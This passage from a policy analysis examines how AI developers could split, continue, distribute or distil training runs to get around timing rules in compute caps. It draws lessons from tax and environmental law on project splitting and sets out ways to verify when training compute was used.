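Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, give a reason why developers can't extend one model forever at full benefit. In more than 450 training runs, with base models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, they trained each base on general text and then continued with computer code or mathematics. In other runs they enlarged the base before continuing. The loss after the second stage fitted

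L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ and D₂ are the tokens in the first and second stages and the other letters on the right are positive constants. A longer first stage gives the second a better start. It also moves the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each additional token helps less. The same pattern appeared when they continued from a checkpoint saved before the cooldown, so a constant learning rate doesn't remove the problem.

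In one test, researchers doubled a half-billion-parameter model to 1 billion parameters by copying its layers. The enlarged model performed better at first, but a new 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the same number of second-stage tokens eventually overtook it, even though the comparison did not count the compute used to train the original model.

This makes it somewhat less worrying that an accrual rule lets a model add compute every year, because compute added later may improve the model less than the total suggests. If so, lineage compute would overstate the model's capability, and a developer near a size ceiling would do better to train a new model from scratch.

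I wouldn't rely on this effect to enforce a cap, though. Ibrahim and colleagues' smaller model had already been trained on about 740 tokens per parameter, and continued training on similar English text still worked well. Liew and Kato's formula predicts that lightly trained bases eventually overtake heavily trained ones. They tested this by training a small model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results were too noisy to tell.

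### Training branches apart and merging them

Developers can also train copies of a model in parallel. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained separate "expert" models on subjects such as scientific or legal text, with no communication between them. The combined experts predicted text better than one ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute. The data had to be divided by subject, because combining models trained on random portions of it worked poorly.

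*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines the experts, which that method leaves as separate models, into a single network. It keeps part of each expert intact, averages their remaining weights, adds a component that chooses between the intact parts for each token, and then trains the whole network a little further. The resulting mixture-of-experts model has more parameters than any of the original experts. Its last recorded training run may be small, although the model also depends on several earlier large runs.

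Merging therefore works best in cases like the earlier example of a programming model and a biology model built on the same base. The branches don't interact until they are merged, so a developer could train them in different years or have another company train one. Merging can lower accuracy, as it did in the *MeMo* experiment.

A developer that wants to divide one general-purpose run at random has to let the parts exchange what they learn much more often.

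### One run spread over several sites

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is a method for training one model across several sites. Each site gets its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. The copies train independently for a set number of steps, often 30. The system then averages the changes they have made, uses the average to update a shared model, and sends that model back to every site. Ordinary large-scale training combines the work of all the chips after every step, so the chips need much faster connections.

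*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, 20 per parameter for nearly all models. In the ordinary runs, loss was proportional to N^(−0.0953), where N is the number of parameters. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute rises with N², so the compute needed to reach a given loss is roughly proportional to the loss to the power −2/0.0953, or −21. This relationship can be used to roughly convert differences in loss to differences in compute.

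| Model | Copies | Change in loss | An ordinary run would reach the same loss with about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million parameters | 8 | +3.1% | 47% less compute |
| 2.4 billion | 8 | +1.1% | 20% less |
| 10 billion | 4 | +0.29% | 6% less |
| 10 billion | 2 | −0.19% | 4% more |

A small difference in loss can represent a sizable waste of compute, as the 2.4-billion-parameter model shows. The loss penalty from dividing the run fell steadily as models grew from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, but it is less clear that it keeps falling in larger models. With four copies, the loss was 0.18% worse than ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% worse at 10 billion. The researchers predicted the settings for these two sizes instead of tuning them, and the increase may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that the gap disappears in frontier models.

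*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 copies of models with 178 million and 512 million parameters. At the smaller size, all the methods with infrequent communication became worse than ordinary training as the number of copies rose. A better way of merging the updates reduced the loss, but the results were still worse than with ordinary training.

Splitting training across a moderate number of groups looks better in the latest large test. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with eight groups of chips that don't wait for one another. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. The method also matched ordinary training at 9 billion parameters and 141 billion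 tokens. Benchmark averages are less sensitive than loss, so they might not show a gap like the one Charles and colleagues found.

The team also added chips partway through a run. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens, gradually increasing the number of chip groups from four to 16. This cut the training time by 38% with the same total compute and nearly the same scores. A similar saving on a 95-day run would be about 36 days. A developer with spare chips could therefore finish in December instead of January, or use fewer chips and finish later, and a completion-date rule would reward such changes.

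Training at several sites is still fairly easy to recognize as one run because the sites exchange weights often. Charles and colleagues estimate that each training step of a model with 405 billion parameters takes 26 seconds. At that speed, copies that synchronize every 30 steps exchange weights every 13 minutes, and copies that synchronize every 300 steps do so about every two hours. But a rule that measured each data center separately could miss most of the compute.

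### When a teacher saves compute

Whether distillation saves compute depends on what the developer counts. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) works out when it does, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. It adds up the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce its predictions, and to train the teacher.

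For example, suppose a teacher with 8 billion parameters trains on 160 billion tokens, and a student with 2 billion parameters then learns from it on 100 billion. At the standard six operations per parameter per token for training and two for prediction, the totals are:

| What the count includes | Total (10^21 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.8 |
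| Training the student and training the teacher | 8.9 |
| All three | 10.5 |

Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student in this example, because the teacher is four times larger. The EU's method would come closest to the second row.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation never beat ordinary training at the same total compute when that total included the teacher's training. If the teacher already exists, or the developer will also use it for other purposes, distillation is more efficient up to a certain amount of student compute, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up.

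Even when the teacher model already exists, distillation doesn't always save compute. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) counted the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it. Distillation still used compute less efficiently than ordinary training in two of the three teacher-student pairs tested. All the models were small and trained on books.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, challenge the assumption that the teacher must be better than the student. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, mixing the teacher's predictions with ordinary training. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens still raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by a relative 1.3%, though it made the student slightly worse at predicting text like its training data. They tried several mixtures for each teacher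 and reported the best, so gains this small may be partly luck.

Their figures also support the finding that training a teacher for only one student is wasteful. A teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same number of tokens, improved the student's accuracy by 1.5%. Training both models and running the teacher takes about 2.3 times the compute of training the student alone. Training a single model of that size on twice as many tokens takes 2.0 times the compute and improved accuracy by about 4.5%.

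A size ceiling that counts the teacher in full therefore removes the advantage of distillation, and ordinary training is usually the better choice. Under a spending cap, which counts the teacher only once, distilling a family of models from it can still be worthwhile.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

| Way of dividing training | Cost to the developer | Largest direct comparison |
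|---|---|---|
| Continuing on new data, with some old data mixed in | Small | 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Extending a constant-rate run | Very small, plus repeated cooldowns | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Two to eight loosely connected sites | From none to about a fifth of the compute in models above 2 billion parameters | 3 × 10^22 |
| Many loosely connected sites | Larger, and rising with the number of sites | Models up to 512 million parameters |
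| Separate branches merged at the end | Small or none if divided by subject, large if divided at random | No comparable figure |
| Training a teacher for a single student | A worse model for the same total compute | Models up to 12.6 billion parameters |

The largest of these experiments used about 1/3,000 of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The results that favor dividing training could weaken at that scale. The most likely reason is the saturation that Liew and Kato found, since commercial base models have often been trained on far more text per parameter than the 10-billion-parameter model that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

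Commercial practice provides some of the missing evidence on continued training. Ibrahim and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which continued training its V2 model on 6 trillion tokens, greatly improving its programming while keeping most of its language ability. DeepSeek and probably other companies have since each sold several models built on one base. They presumably wouldn't do so if continuing wasted much of their compute, but their choices don't show how good a model trained from scratch would have been.

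The exact sizes of the losses are less reliable. Figures such as 6% or 20% come from particular models and settings, and developers have strong incentives to improve the methods if a cap makes them valuable. Regulators should assume that a well-resourced developer can continue a model or spread its training over a few sites with little loss, and should count all the compute in either case.

These experiments also provide very little evidence about reinforcement learning. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team report that their method doesn't harm later training, but nearly all the comparisons stop at pretraining. A developer could divide reinforcement learning between periods or between branches of a model, but there is no similar evidence on how much capability the model would lose.

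## How tax and environmental law treat projects that cross a deadline

Because AI developers can stop, extend and divide training at little cost, they could plan their runs around whatever timing rule a cap used. Defense contractors, wind farm developers and factory owners have had similar opportunities under tax and environmental law for decades, and their behavior is useful evidence of how such rules work in practice. The comparisons with training runs are my own.

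### Taxing contracts that last several years

Building a warship or a bridge can take years, so tax law needs a rule for when the contractor earned its profit. Before 1986, American contractors could use either of two methods (*Tutor-Saliba Corp. v. Comm'r*, U.S. Tax Court, 2000). The completed-contract method, which works like a completion-date rule, taxed the whole profit in the year the contract ended. The percentage-of-completion method, a form of accrual, taxed the profit in stages as the work progressed.

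Suppose a contractor agrees to build something for $100 million, and the work costs it $80 million over three years.

| Year | Costs ($ million) | Share complete at year end | Profit reported, completed-contract | Profit reported, percentage-of-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25% | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 75% | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 5 |

The profit is $20 million under both methods, but the completed-contract method postpones the tax on $15 million of it. The advantage lasts longer for a company that always has work in progress. If the contractor starts an identical contract every year, it reports $20 million a year from the third year onward under either method. But under the completed-contract method, it also ends each of those years with another $20 million of profit earned but not yet reported, for as long as it keeps winning contracts. Similarly, if an AI developer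 under a completion-date cap always had a run in progress, it would always have used some compute that no allowance had yet covered.

Large defense contractors relied heavily on the method. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, checked the 1987 annual reports of 78 of the largest and found that 44 did not report using it, but those 44 held only 17% of the group's contract dollars. Companies that did use it held most of the rest. GAO's earlier report *Tax Policy* (1986) had urged Congress to allow the method only where a contractor could show that it had no dependable way to estimate its remaining costs or its progress. Congress largely agreed in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which kept the method for small construction contractors. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) also allows a hybrid method for certain ships and homes.

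Other long-term contracts now have to use percentage-of-completion under section 460 of the tax code. The text in Tax Notes' *Special rules for long-term contracts* defines the percentage by comparing the costs incurred by the end of the year with the estimated total:

share complete = costs so far / estimated total costs

revenue for the year = contract price × share complete − revenue already reported

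Contractors have some room to manipulate the estimate. If the contractor in the example expected total costs of $100 million, it would report revenue of $20 million in the first year and $40 million in the second. Those amounts equal its costs in those years, so it would report no profit until the third year, as under the old method. For this reason, the regulations in Tax Notes' *Long-term contracts* generally require contractors to apply a "look-back" after completion, in which they recalculate each year's income with the final figures and pay interest on any tax they should have paid earlier. The final figures can still be contentious. In *Tutor-Saliba*, the contractor challenged a look-back regulation on how to treat payments still in dispute.

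Accrual would be simpler for compute than for profit. A contractor has to estimate a contract's total cost to work out what share of it is complete, but a developer can measure the compute it used in December without knowing how much the whole run will take.

Tax law's remedy for mistakes would work poorly under a compute cap, however. Interest compensates the government for late tax, but a developer that undercounted its compute has already trained the model and can copy it. A regulator could subtract the excess from the next year's allowance, but that would amount to borrowing from a future allowance, which we assume the cap forbids. Compute may also be harder to verify than costs, which can be checked against suppliers' invoices and customers' payments. A developer that trains on its own chips may hold the only detailed record of its training runs.

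### Starting construction to keep a tax credit

A 2025 US law phases out tax credits for wind and solar power that are worth at least 30% of a project's cost. Under its start-date rule, a project that began construction by July 4, 2026 can still qualify. Projects that began later face a completion-date rule and have to be operating by the end of 2027.

*Court Decision Reopens Five Percent Safe Harbor Pathway*, a note by the accounting firm Weaver, describes the two tests that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has generally recognized since 2013 for whether a project has started. A developer passes the physical-work test by beginning significant physical work, and the 5% test by paying or incurring at least 5% of the project's total cost. Under either test, the developer must then keep making progress toward completion.

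The IRS's *Beginning of Construction Requirements* (2025) explains what counts as physical work. Starting to dig a wind turbine's foundation is enough, and so is having a factory begin making custom components under a binding contract. Planning, getting permits, clearing the site and test drilling don't count. The test depends on the nature of the work, not its extent or cost, so no minimum amount is required.

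The same notice requires continuous progress. The IRS treats this requirement as met if a project enters service by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year construction began. A project begun on August 20, 2025 therefore has until December 31, 2029. If a project enters service later, the IRS looks at the circumstances and excuses delays beyond the developer's control, such as storms, slow permits and supply shortages.

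That 2025 notice also withdrew the 5% test for wind projects and for all but small solar projects, unless construction had begun before September 2, 2025. An executive order had told the Treasury to stop developers from artificially speeding up projects to qualify. The IRS wanted developers to have built "a substantial portion" of each qualifying project by the deadline. The physical-work test that it kept seems unlikely to ensure this, since a developer can pass it by starting to dig one foundation.

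A federal court vacated the IRS notice that had eliminated the five percent safe harbor, holding it arbitrary and capricious, Bloomberg Government's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Notice Eliminating Five Percent Safe Harbor* (2026) reported. The IRS had not adequately explained why it abandoned a longstanding definition, according to *US judge scraps Trump policy restricting wind, solar tax breaks* (Groom, 2026). But the ruling came on June 6, 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, and *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (Acharya, 2026) quoted a tax lawyer who expected it to have little effect. Developers had spent nine of the last ten months before the deadline under a definition that turned out to be invalid. A compute law that used start dates would do better to define "start" in the statute, because courts could correct an agency's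 definition too late for most of the runs it affected.

Many developers started early. *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* (Groom, 2026) reported a preliminary estimate that developers had effectively secured credits for more than 200 gigawatts of solar projects, nearly as much as all existing US solar capacity. *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (Marketplace, 2026) found a similar rush in wind power, with turbine orders from April to June at their highest in three years.

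Demand from AI data centers also encouraged these projects, so the deadline doesn't account for all of them. Still, many of the solar projects had no buyer for their electricity when their developers secured the credits, which would be hard to explain without a deadline. One research organization expects the backlog to sustain installations until the end of the decade. A start-date deadline can thus keep affecting how much companies build for years after it passes.

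AI developers facing a lower compute limit could start early with far less effort. In the earlier example of a six-month run, the first update to the model's weights might take seconds, while using 5% of the compute would take nine days. A 5% test would still let the run grow to 20 times its size at the deadline, but it would limit how many runs a developer could start. In the last month before the deadline, a developer could use the same chips to qualify only three runs of this size at 5% each, compared with thousands at one update each.

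The requirement of continuous progress is worth copying, but with a much shorter window. Four years is reasonable for a wind farm, but the large training runs with published durations took about three months. A cap could, for example, let a run keep its start date if it finished within six months, and the developer would have to explain any longer delay. The IRS excuses delays that a government requests in writing for public safety. The same rule would not excuse an AI developer that chose to pause a run for safety reasons, because the developer controls that decision. A compute rule should probably excuse such pauses up to some maximum length.

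A checkpoint also differs from a turbine in that a developer can copy it. Under the IRS notice, an energy developer may move its own components to another site and keep the early start date, but an unrelated company that buys only the components may not claim that date. Each component still goes into only one project. An AI developer could continue copies of one early checkpoint into a hundred different models and claim the old date for all of them. To prevent this, a compute rule would have to let only one continuation keep the date, or count all of them together against the old limit.

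The notice also lets a rebuilt facility count as new if its used parts make up no more than 20% of its total value. If the same rule applied to training compute, a continued model would count as new only if the developer added at least four times the compute used to train the original checkpoint. The European Commission's one-third test requires one-twelfth as much added compute. The IRS test is meant to stop old equipment from earning a credit meant for new construction, while the Commission's is meant to identify who is responsible for a significant change. The IRS also values used parts at their current market price, which normally falls with age. The compute used to train a checkpoint never falls, so a fixed percentage would be stricter for old models than for old turbines.

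Developers sometimes want the authorities to treat several projects as one. The IRS treats multiple facilities as one if they operate as a single project, and looks at factors such as common ownership, adjoining land, a shared substation and a single loan. Work on one turbine can then secure the start date for a whole wind farm. Under a start-date cap with a falling limit, AI developers would have a similar reason to argue that a new run was part of an old one, and a regulator that expected them only to split runs would be unprepared.

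### When tax law joins or divides contracts

The completed-contract method gave contractors a reason to combine or divide contracts, because doing so can change when the work is complete. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), two agreements count as one contract only if their prices depend on each other and a "reasonable businessperson" would not have signed one on those terms without the other. A contractor can divide one agreement only if the parts have independent prices and the customer receives or accepts them separately.

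The first two criteria are of little use for most training runs, because a developer training its own model has no customer and therefore no price or delivery date to examine. They could help when one company pays another to continue training its model, because a price that made sense only as part of a larger deal would suggest a joint effort.

The businessperson test is easier to adapt. A regulator could ask whether a sensible developer would have done the first run even if it couldn't do the second. If the developer sold the first model for a year before continuing it, it probably would have. If it stopped without a cooldown and never used the result, the first run looks much more like part of a larger one. A missing cooldown would be weaker evidence if developers replaced cooldowns with weight averaging, as recent experiments suggest they might.

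The regulations also generally treat additional units as a new contract if the customer orders them under an option and the contractor delivers them separately. That makes sense for aircraft, because each one is a separate product. But a continued model contains the results of its earlier training, so treating each continuation as a new run would defeat a size ceiling.

### When changes to a factory count as one project

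New Source Review is a US air pollution program that requires plants to get a permit before making changes that would significantly raise their emissions. If the threshold for some pollutant were 40 tons a year, a plant could try to avoid review by presenting a change that adds 50 tons as two changes that add 25 each. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prevents this by adding together the emissions from changes that are "substantially related", either technically or economically. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2009) sets out this test.

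If a car factory expands its paint line and installs a larger oven to dry the extra painted parts, the EPA would expect to count the two changes together. It would not normally include a boiler change made to supply a steam pump elsewhere, even if the boiler also heats air for the paint line. Two changes can be substantially related even if each could operate alone, as long as one would lose much of its benefit without the other. Joint planning, closeness in time and connected equipment are signs of a relationship, but none is conclusive.

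The EPA does not treat changes as one project just because they happen at the same time. It presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, although evidence of a plan to build in phases can overturn this presumption. The EPA measures the gap between permit approvals or, if there are no permits, between construction start dates. It reasoned that companies are less likely to have split a project deliberately when the gap is long, and that three years usually separates one cycle of planning and funding from the next.

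The best-known decision concerned a 3M research plant in Maplewood, Minnesota. In 1993 the EPA concluded that it should consider the plant's overall expected research activity, even if staff had conceived and funded each project separately. Some of the decision's wording suggested that changes should count as one project whenever they serve a plant's "overall basic purpose". The EPA rejected that idea in its 2009 policy, because almost any investment supports a company's aim of making a profit.

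The EPA took more than a decade to settle on a test. In 2006 it proposed a stricter definition, based on whether one change depended on another, but dropped it after companies and other commenters objected that no precise definition could fit every plant. An environmental group then challenged the 2009 policy. The EPA suspended the policy and in 2010 proposed to revoke it, but *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) kept it. States with their own approved programs may still interpret "project" differently. A single definition is unlikely to settle every case under a compute cap either.

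An AI company resembles the Maplewood plant in that it constantly runs experiments that serve the same general goal. The EPA's reason for rejecting "overall basic purpose" applies equally to AI, because such a broad test would in effect turn a size ceiling into a spending cap. It's reasonable to add up all of a company's research when measuring its total activity, as the 1993 decision did, but a limit on individual models needs a closer connection between the runs it counts together.

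The EPA's test could identify connections that a search for shared weights would miss. A reward model may have little use apart from the model it scores, so the two training runs would probably count as substantially related. So would the runs for a student model and a teacher that a company trained only for that student. A teacher that the company also sold to customers would be a harder case, like the boiler that serves several parts of a factory. The programming and biology models in the earlier example might not count as related if each were just as useful without the other, even if the developer offered both through one interface.

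The three-year presumption would not work for training. The model families described earlier, such as GPT-4o, o1 and o3, each came out within about a year, so it would not have separated any of them. A three-month presumption would be easy to exploit, because a developer can leave a checkpoint idle far more easily than a plant owner can leave construction half finished.

### Dividing projects to avoid environmental assessment

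EU law requires an environmental impact assessment before certain large projects can go ahead. Developers have sometimes avoided the assessment by presenting a large project as several small ones. *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) defines this practice as dividing a larger project into smaller units before or during the assessment procedure.

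An environmental group objected that the northern section of the M30, a ring road around Madrid, had no environmental assessment. The EU's Court of Justice decided that the assessment rules cover urban roads, and that authorities cannot exempt a scheme by splitting it into smaller projects. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* noted that the ruling did little for the M30 because the road was almost complete by then.

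English courts have since had to decide what counts as a single project. Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one* describes the test as whether the proposals are "integral parts of an inevitably more substantial development". In Burridge v Breckland (2013), the Court of Appeal applied this test to a fuel gas plant and a heat and power plant about a kilometer away. The court held that they were one project because an underground pipe would carry the gas between them, according to Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting*.

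Larkfleet, a construction company, later argued unsuccessfully that a new road near Grantham and the housing development it would serve were also one project. According to IEMA's *When two developments constitute a single project*, the same court accepted that they were connected but found them independent enough to be separate. The court also confirmed that the decision belonged to the local planning authority, so two authorities could reasonably reach different conclusions about similar cases. Under a compute cap that applied to several countries, the same discretion would give developers a reason to choose the most lenient regulator.

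A checkpoint and a run that continues from it are at least as closely connected as the projects in Burridge, because the second run cannot begin without the first run's weights. Two continuations of the same base are more like the road and the housing. They have something in common, but either could go ahead without the other until the developer merged them.

The prohibition on splitting is not a general principle of EU law. Stangl's *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive* discusses a January 2022 judgment on oil and gas exploration. The court held that dividing a large exploration project to fit within national size limits did not in itself breach the Hydrocarbons Directive, which leaves governments considerable discretion. A court could read a compute law the same way if the law set a ceiling per run and had no rule on splitting. Including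 a rule against splitting would be safer than relying on judges to infer one from the law's purpose.

English planning law also lets authorities consider the combined effects of two developments without treating them as one project, which is generally a narrower exercise. This weaker measure would suit some groups of training runs. For example, a regulator could examine what a developer's separate programming and biology models could do together without counting their compute together against the ceiling.

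A late ruling like the one on the M30 would be even less useful for AI. Roads take years to build, but a developer could finish a second run in three months, long before a court had decided whether it belonged with the first. The regulator would need to decide this before the second run began. Similarly, in a 2023 case about a development in a World Heritage Site, the EU court ruled that authorities may not grant permits for individual buildings in a larger urban development until they have completed any required assessment of the whole, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria*.

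For training, the equivalent would be for the regulator to make developers declare any planned continuation before they started the first run, and to approve the total compute. This would work less well than it does for buildings, because a city can see on the developer's plans where the remaining buildings will go, but an AI developer may not know whether it will continue from a checkpoint until it has tested the model. The regulator would therefore also have to require approval for any later run that used the checkpoint, whatever the developer had planned.

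## Records that show when training compute was used

A regulator that approves a run's total compute in advance still has to check afterwards what the developer did. How hard that is depends on the timing rule.

Under a start-date rule, the inspector has to find the first update to the weights that end up in the finished model and confirm that no earlier training contributed to it. Under a completion-date rule, the inspector has to find the last update and get some assurance that training stopped there. Under an accrual rule, the inspector needs to know only how much compute was used on each side of a period boundary, regardless of which models it went into. Under a running-total rule, the inspector needs to know how much compute has been used so far on one model. If that model started from a checkpoint, the inspector also has to trace the earlier weights it came from to calculate its lineage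 compute.

When compute limits rise over time, a developer usually gains by making training look later than it was, and when they fall, by making it look earlier. Some kinds of evidence can reveal backdating but not postdating, or the reverse.

### Logging every workload

Dean and Larsen's plan for pacing AI includes a scheme for logging compute by date, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A company first sets up a database with an entry for every workload on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. For a research and development job, it also lists the owner, the code and datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started.

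The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because newer chips do more work per hour. AI classifiers and staff identify which workloads could make models more capable, including any that also improve safety. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle, for example in spare chips or new racks.

A public disclosure follows, perhaps every two weeks. It gives the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and it describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classed as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen propose drawing the sample in proportion to the compute each project used, which makes it hard to hide a large mislabeled project. A project that used 10% of the compute in this class would have about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws.

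Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this into two tasks, confirming that the company used the compute the auditor can see as it claimed and that it has no other compute. Every timing rule requires the search for hidden compute, because a developer could use it to evade even a rule that only requires approval before a run.

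Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version of their scheme too easily for it to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditor. They based this estimate on reasoning about how companies might cheat and how auditors could respond, not on a trial audit. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the problem urgent. The 6% figure is therefore better treated as a target than as a known error rate.

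How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. Under their 15% cap, an error of 6% of the company's whole compute could hide a true share of 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. An error of 6% in the reported share would hide a true share of only 15.9%. The six-month run in the earlier example used about 0.01 units a day against an annual allowance of 1.0 for 2027, so an error of 6% of that allowance equals about six days of training.

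The scheme would need a few changes to support a periodic cap. A run from December 1 to January 27 could be logged as one entry with one time window, so the company would have to close every open entry at the end of the period and start a new one. If the cap were in FLOP, the log would also have to record utilization. A job of 100,000 A100-hours comes to 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP at 30% utilization and 5.6 × 10^22 at 50%.

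A size ceiling also requires the log to record which checkpoint each training run started from. Dean and Larsen require the log to name the model for inference and monitoring, but not for research and development jobs, which include training. An inspector could perhaps work out the starting checkpoint from the code, but it would be much simpler to make the company record it.

### What Anthropic has measured

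In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own compute for the week of July 13 to 20 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). When Anthropic counted only the research and development done by AI, the share was about 12%.

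Anthropic's 6% is close to the share in Dean and Larsen's example company, where research that doesn't improve capabilities takes 4% of all compute and capabilities research takes 64%, making the former about 6% of the two combined. The classifications are similar too. The 6% is unrelated to Dean and Larsen's error estimate. Anthropic calls its figure conservative because it leaves out work that helps both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers.

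These figures suggest that a large developer can already sort its compute by purpose over a dated interval, which is most of what accrual requires. But they are percentages, which an inspector can't compare with an allowance in FLOP, and Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", but at the time the figures were the company's own. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

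METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what the public may see when a company gives an outside evaluator access. METR, an evaluation organization, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. More of the evidence in a compute audit could stay secret, because the public mainly needs to know whether a total was under a limit, though people would still have to trust the auditor.

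### Records held by cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep their own records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that these providers already hold most of the information needed to add up a customer's compute use. They have billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware is running. With this information, they could probably distinguish large-scale training from inference and estimate how much compute a workload used, without seeing the customer's code or data.

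This is a judgment about feasibility, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion as an open problem. But billing is a mature practice, and invoices are dated. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. If a customer reserves a cluster for a year, the bill gives only an upper limit on how much compute the customer used, so the inspector would also need the hardware data.

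Cloud records are much weaker evidence of whether one training run continued from another. A provider can see that a customer ran two large training jobs, one in December and one in February, but not whether the February job began from the December weights. Heim and colleagues say that checking finer details, such as the type of training data, requires direct access to the customer's code and data, and the same seems true of the starting weights. They hope that "confidential computing" services, which process data without exposing it, will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

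Cloud providers may be able to detect some training runs that developers have split up. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* examines how developers might divide or alter workloads to avoid regulation, and derives a detection method from realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can observe. A developer that used several providers would be harder to catch unless those providers pooled their records.

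Some of the largest developers own their data centers. Heim and colleagues would extend the same duties to a company's internal use of its own chips. This would close a legal gap, but the records would no longer be independent of the developer.

### Fixing a snapshot in time

Checkpoints can supply some of the missing history. An inspector can use a hash, a short string calculated from a file, to establish that a checkpoint existed by a particular time. Changing one number in the file changes the hash, and with a secure method nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

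Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint at midnight on December 31 and sends its hash to the regulator, which records the time of arrival. In March the regulator asks for the checkpoint and recalculates the hash. If the hashes match, those exact weights existed by the end of December. The regulator did not have to store the weights in the meantime and could not have reconstructed them from the hash.

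Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a developer first hand over only hashes of the whole training transcript, meaning the record of a run's data, settings and checkpoints. An inspector would later check the transcript by a method that keeps the raw data hidden.

A hash shows that weights existed by a certain date, but they could be older. It is good evidence when a limit is about to fall and a developer claims that its run began in time. It helps less when limits rise, because an old checkpoint hashed in January looks the same as a new one. Chip logs can catch some of the resulting errors. The six-month run in the earlier example used 0.3 units a month and had reached 0.9 by New Year. If the developer reported totals of 0.7 for December 31 and 1.2 for January 31, it would be claiming 0.5 units of training in a month when its chips could do only 0.3.

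A regulator could also establish the earliest time at which some training could have happened. It could publish an unpredictable number at midnight and require developers to use it to shuffle their training data from then on. Nobody could have done that training before the number existed, and an inspector could check the data order by repeating part of the run. This would go beyond the methods that researchers have tested.

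Hashes take almost no storage, but Shavit notes that each checkpoint behind them may take terabytes. At one terabyte each, hourly checkpoints of a 95-day run would take 2,280 terabytes, and daily checkpoints would take 95. *SciCheck* (2026), a system designed for scientific research, reduces the storage needed by combining all the checkpoints from one epoch (a pass through the training data) into a single hash, then keeping only the segments that the inspector selects. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so a regulator would probably set the interval covered by each hash in hours or days instead of epochs.

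### Re-running part of a run

A dated checkpoint doesn't show how much compute produced it. An inspector can check this by repeating the declared training from one checkpoint to the next and comparing the result with the later checkpoint. If they match, the compute for that segment can be calculated from the model's size and the number of training tokens.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how an inspector could apply this technique, known as proof of learning. The inspector first uses a statistical test to check whether the initial weights are random. This is the most direct check on a run's first step, because already trained weights would not look random. The inspector then repeats only some segments, because repeating them all would mean redoing the whole run. If any result differs too much from the declared checkpoint, the inspector rejects the record. One suggestion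 is to pick the segments in which the weights changed most, but in 2023 no selection method had a formal guarantee of security.

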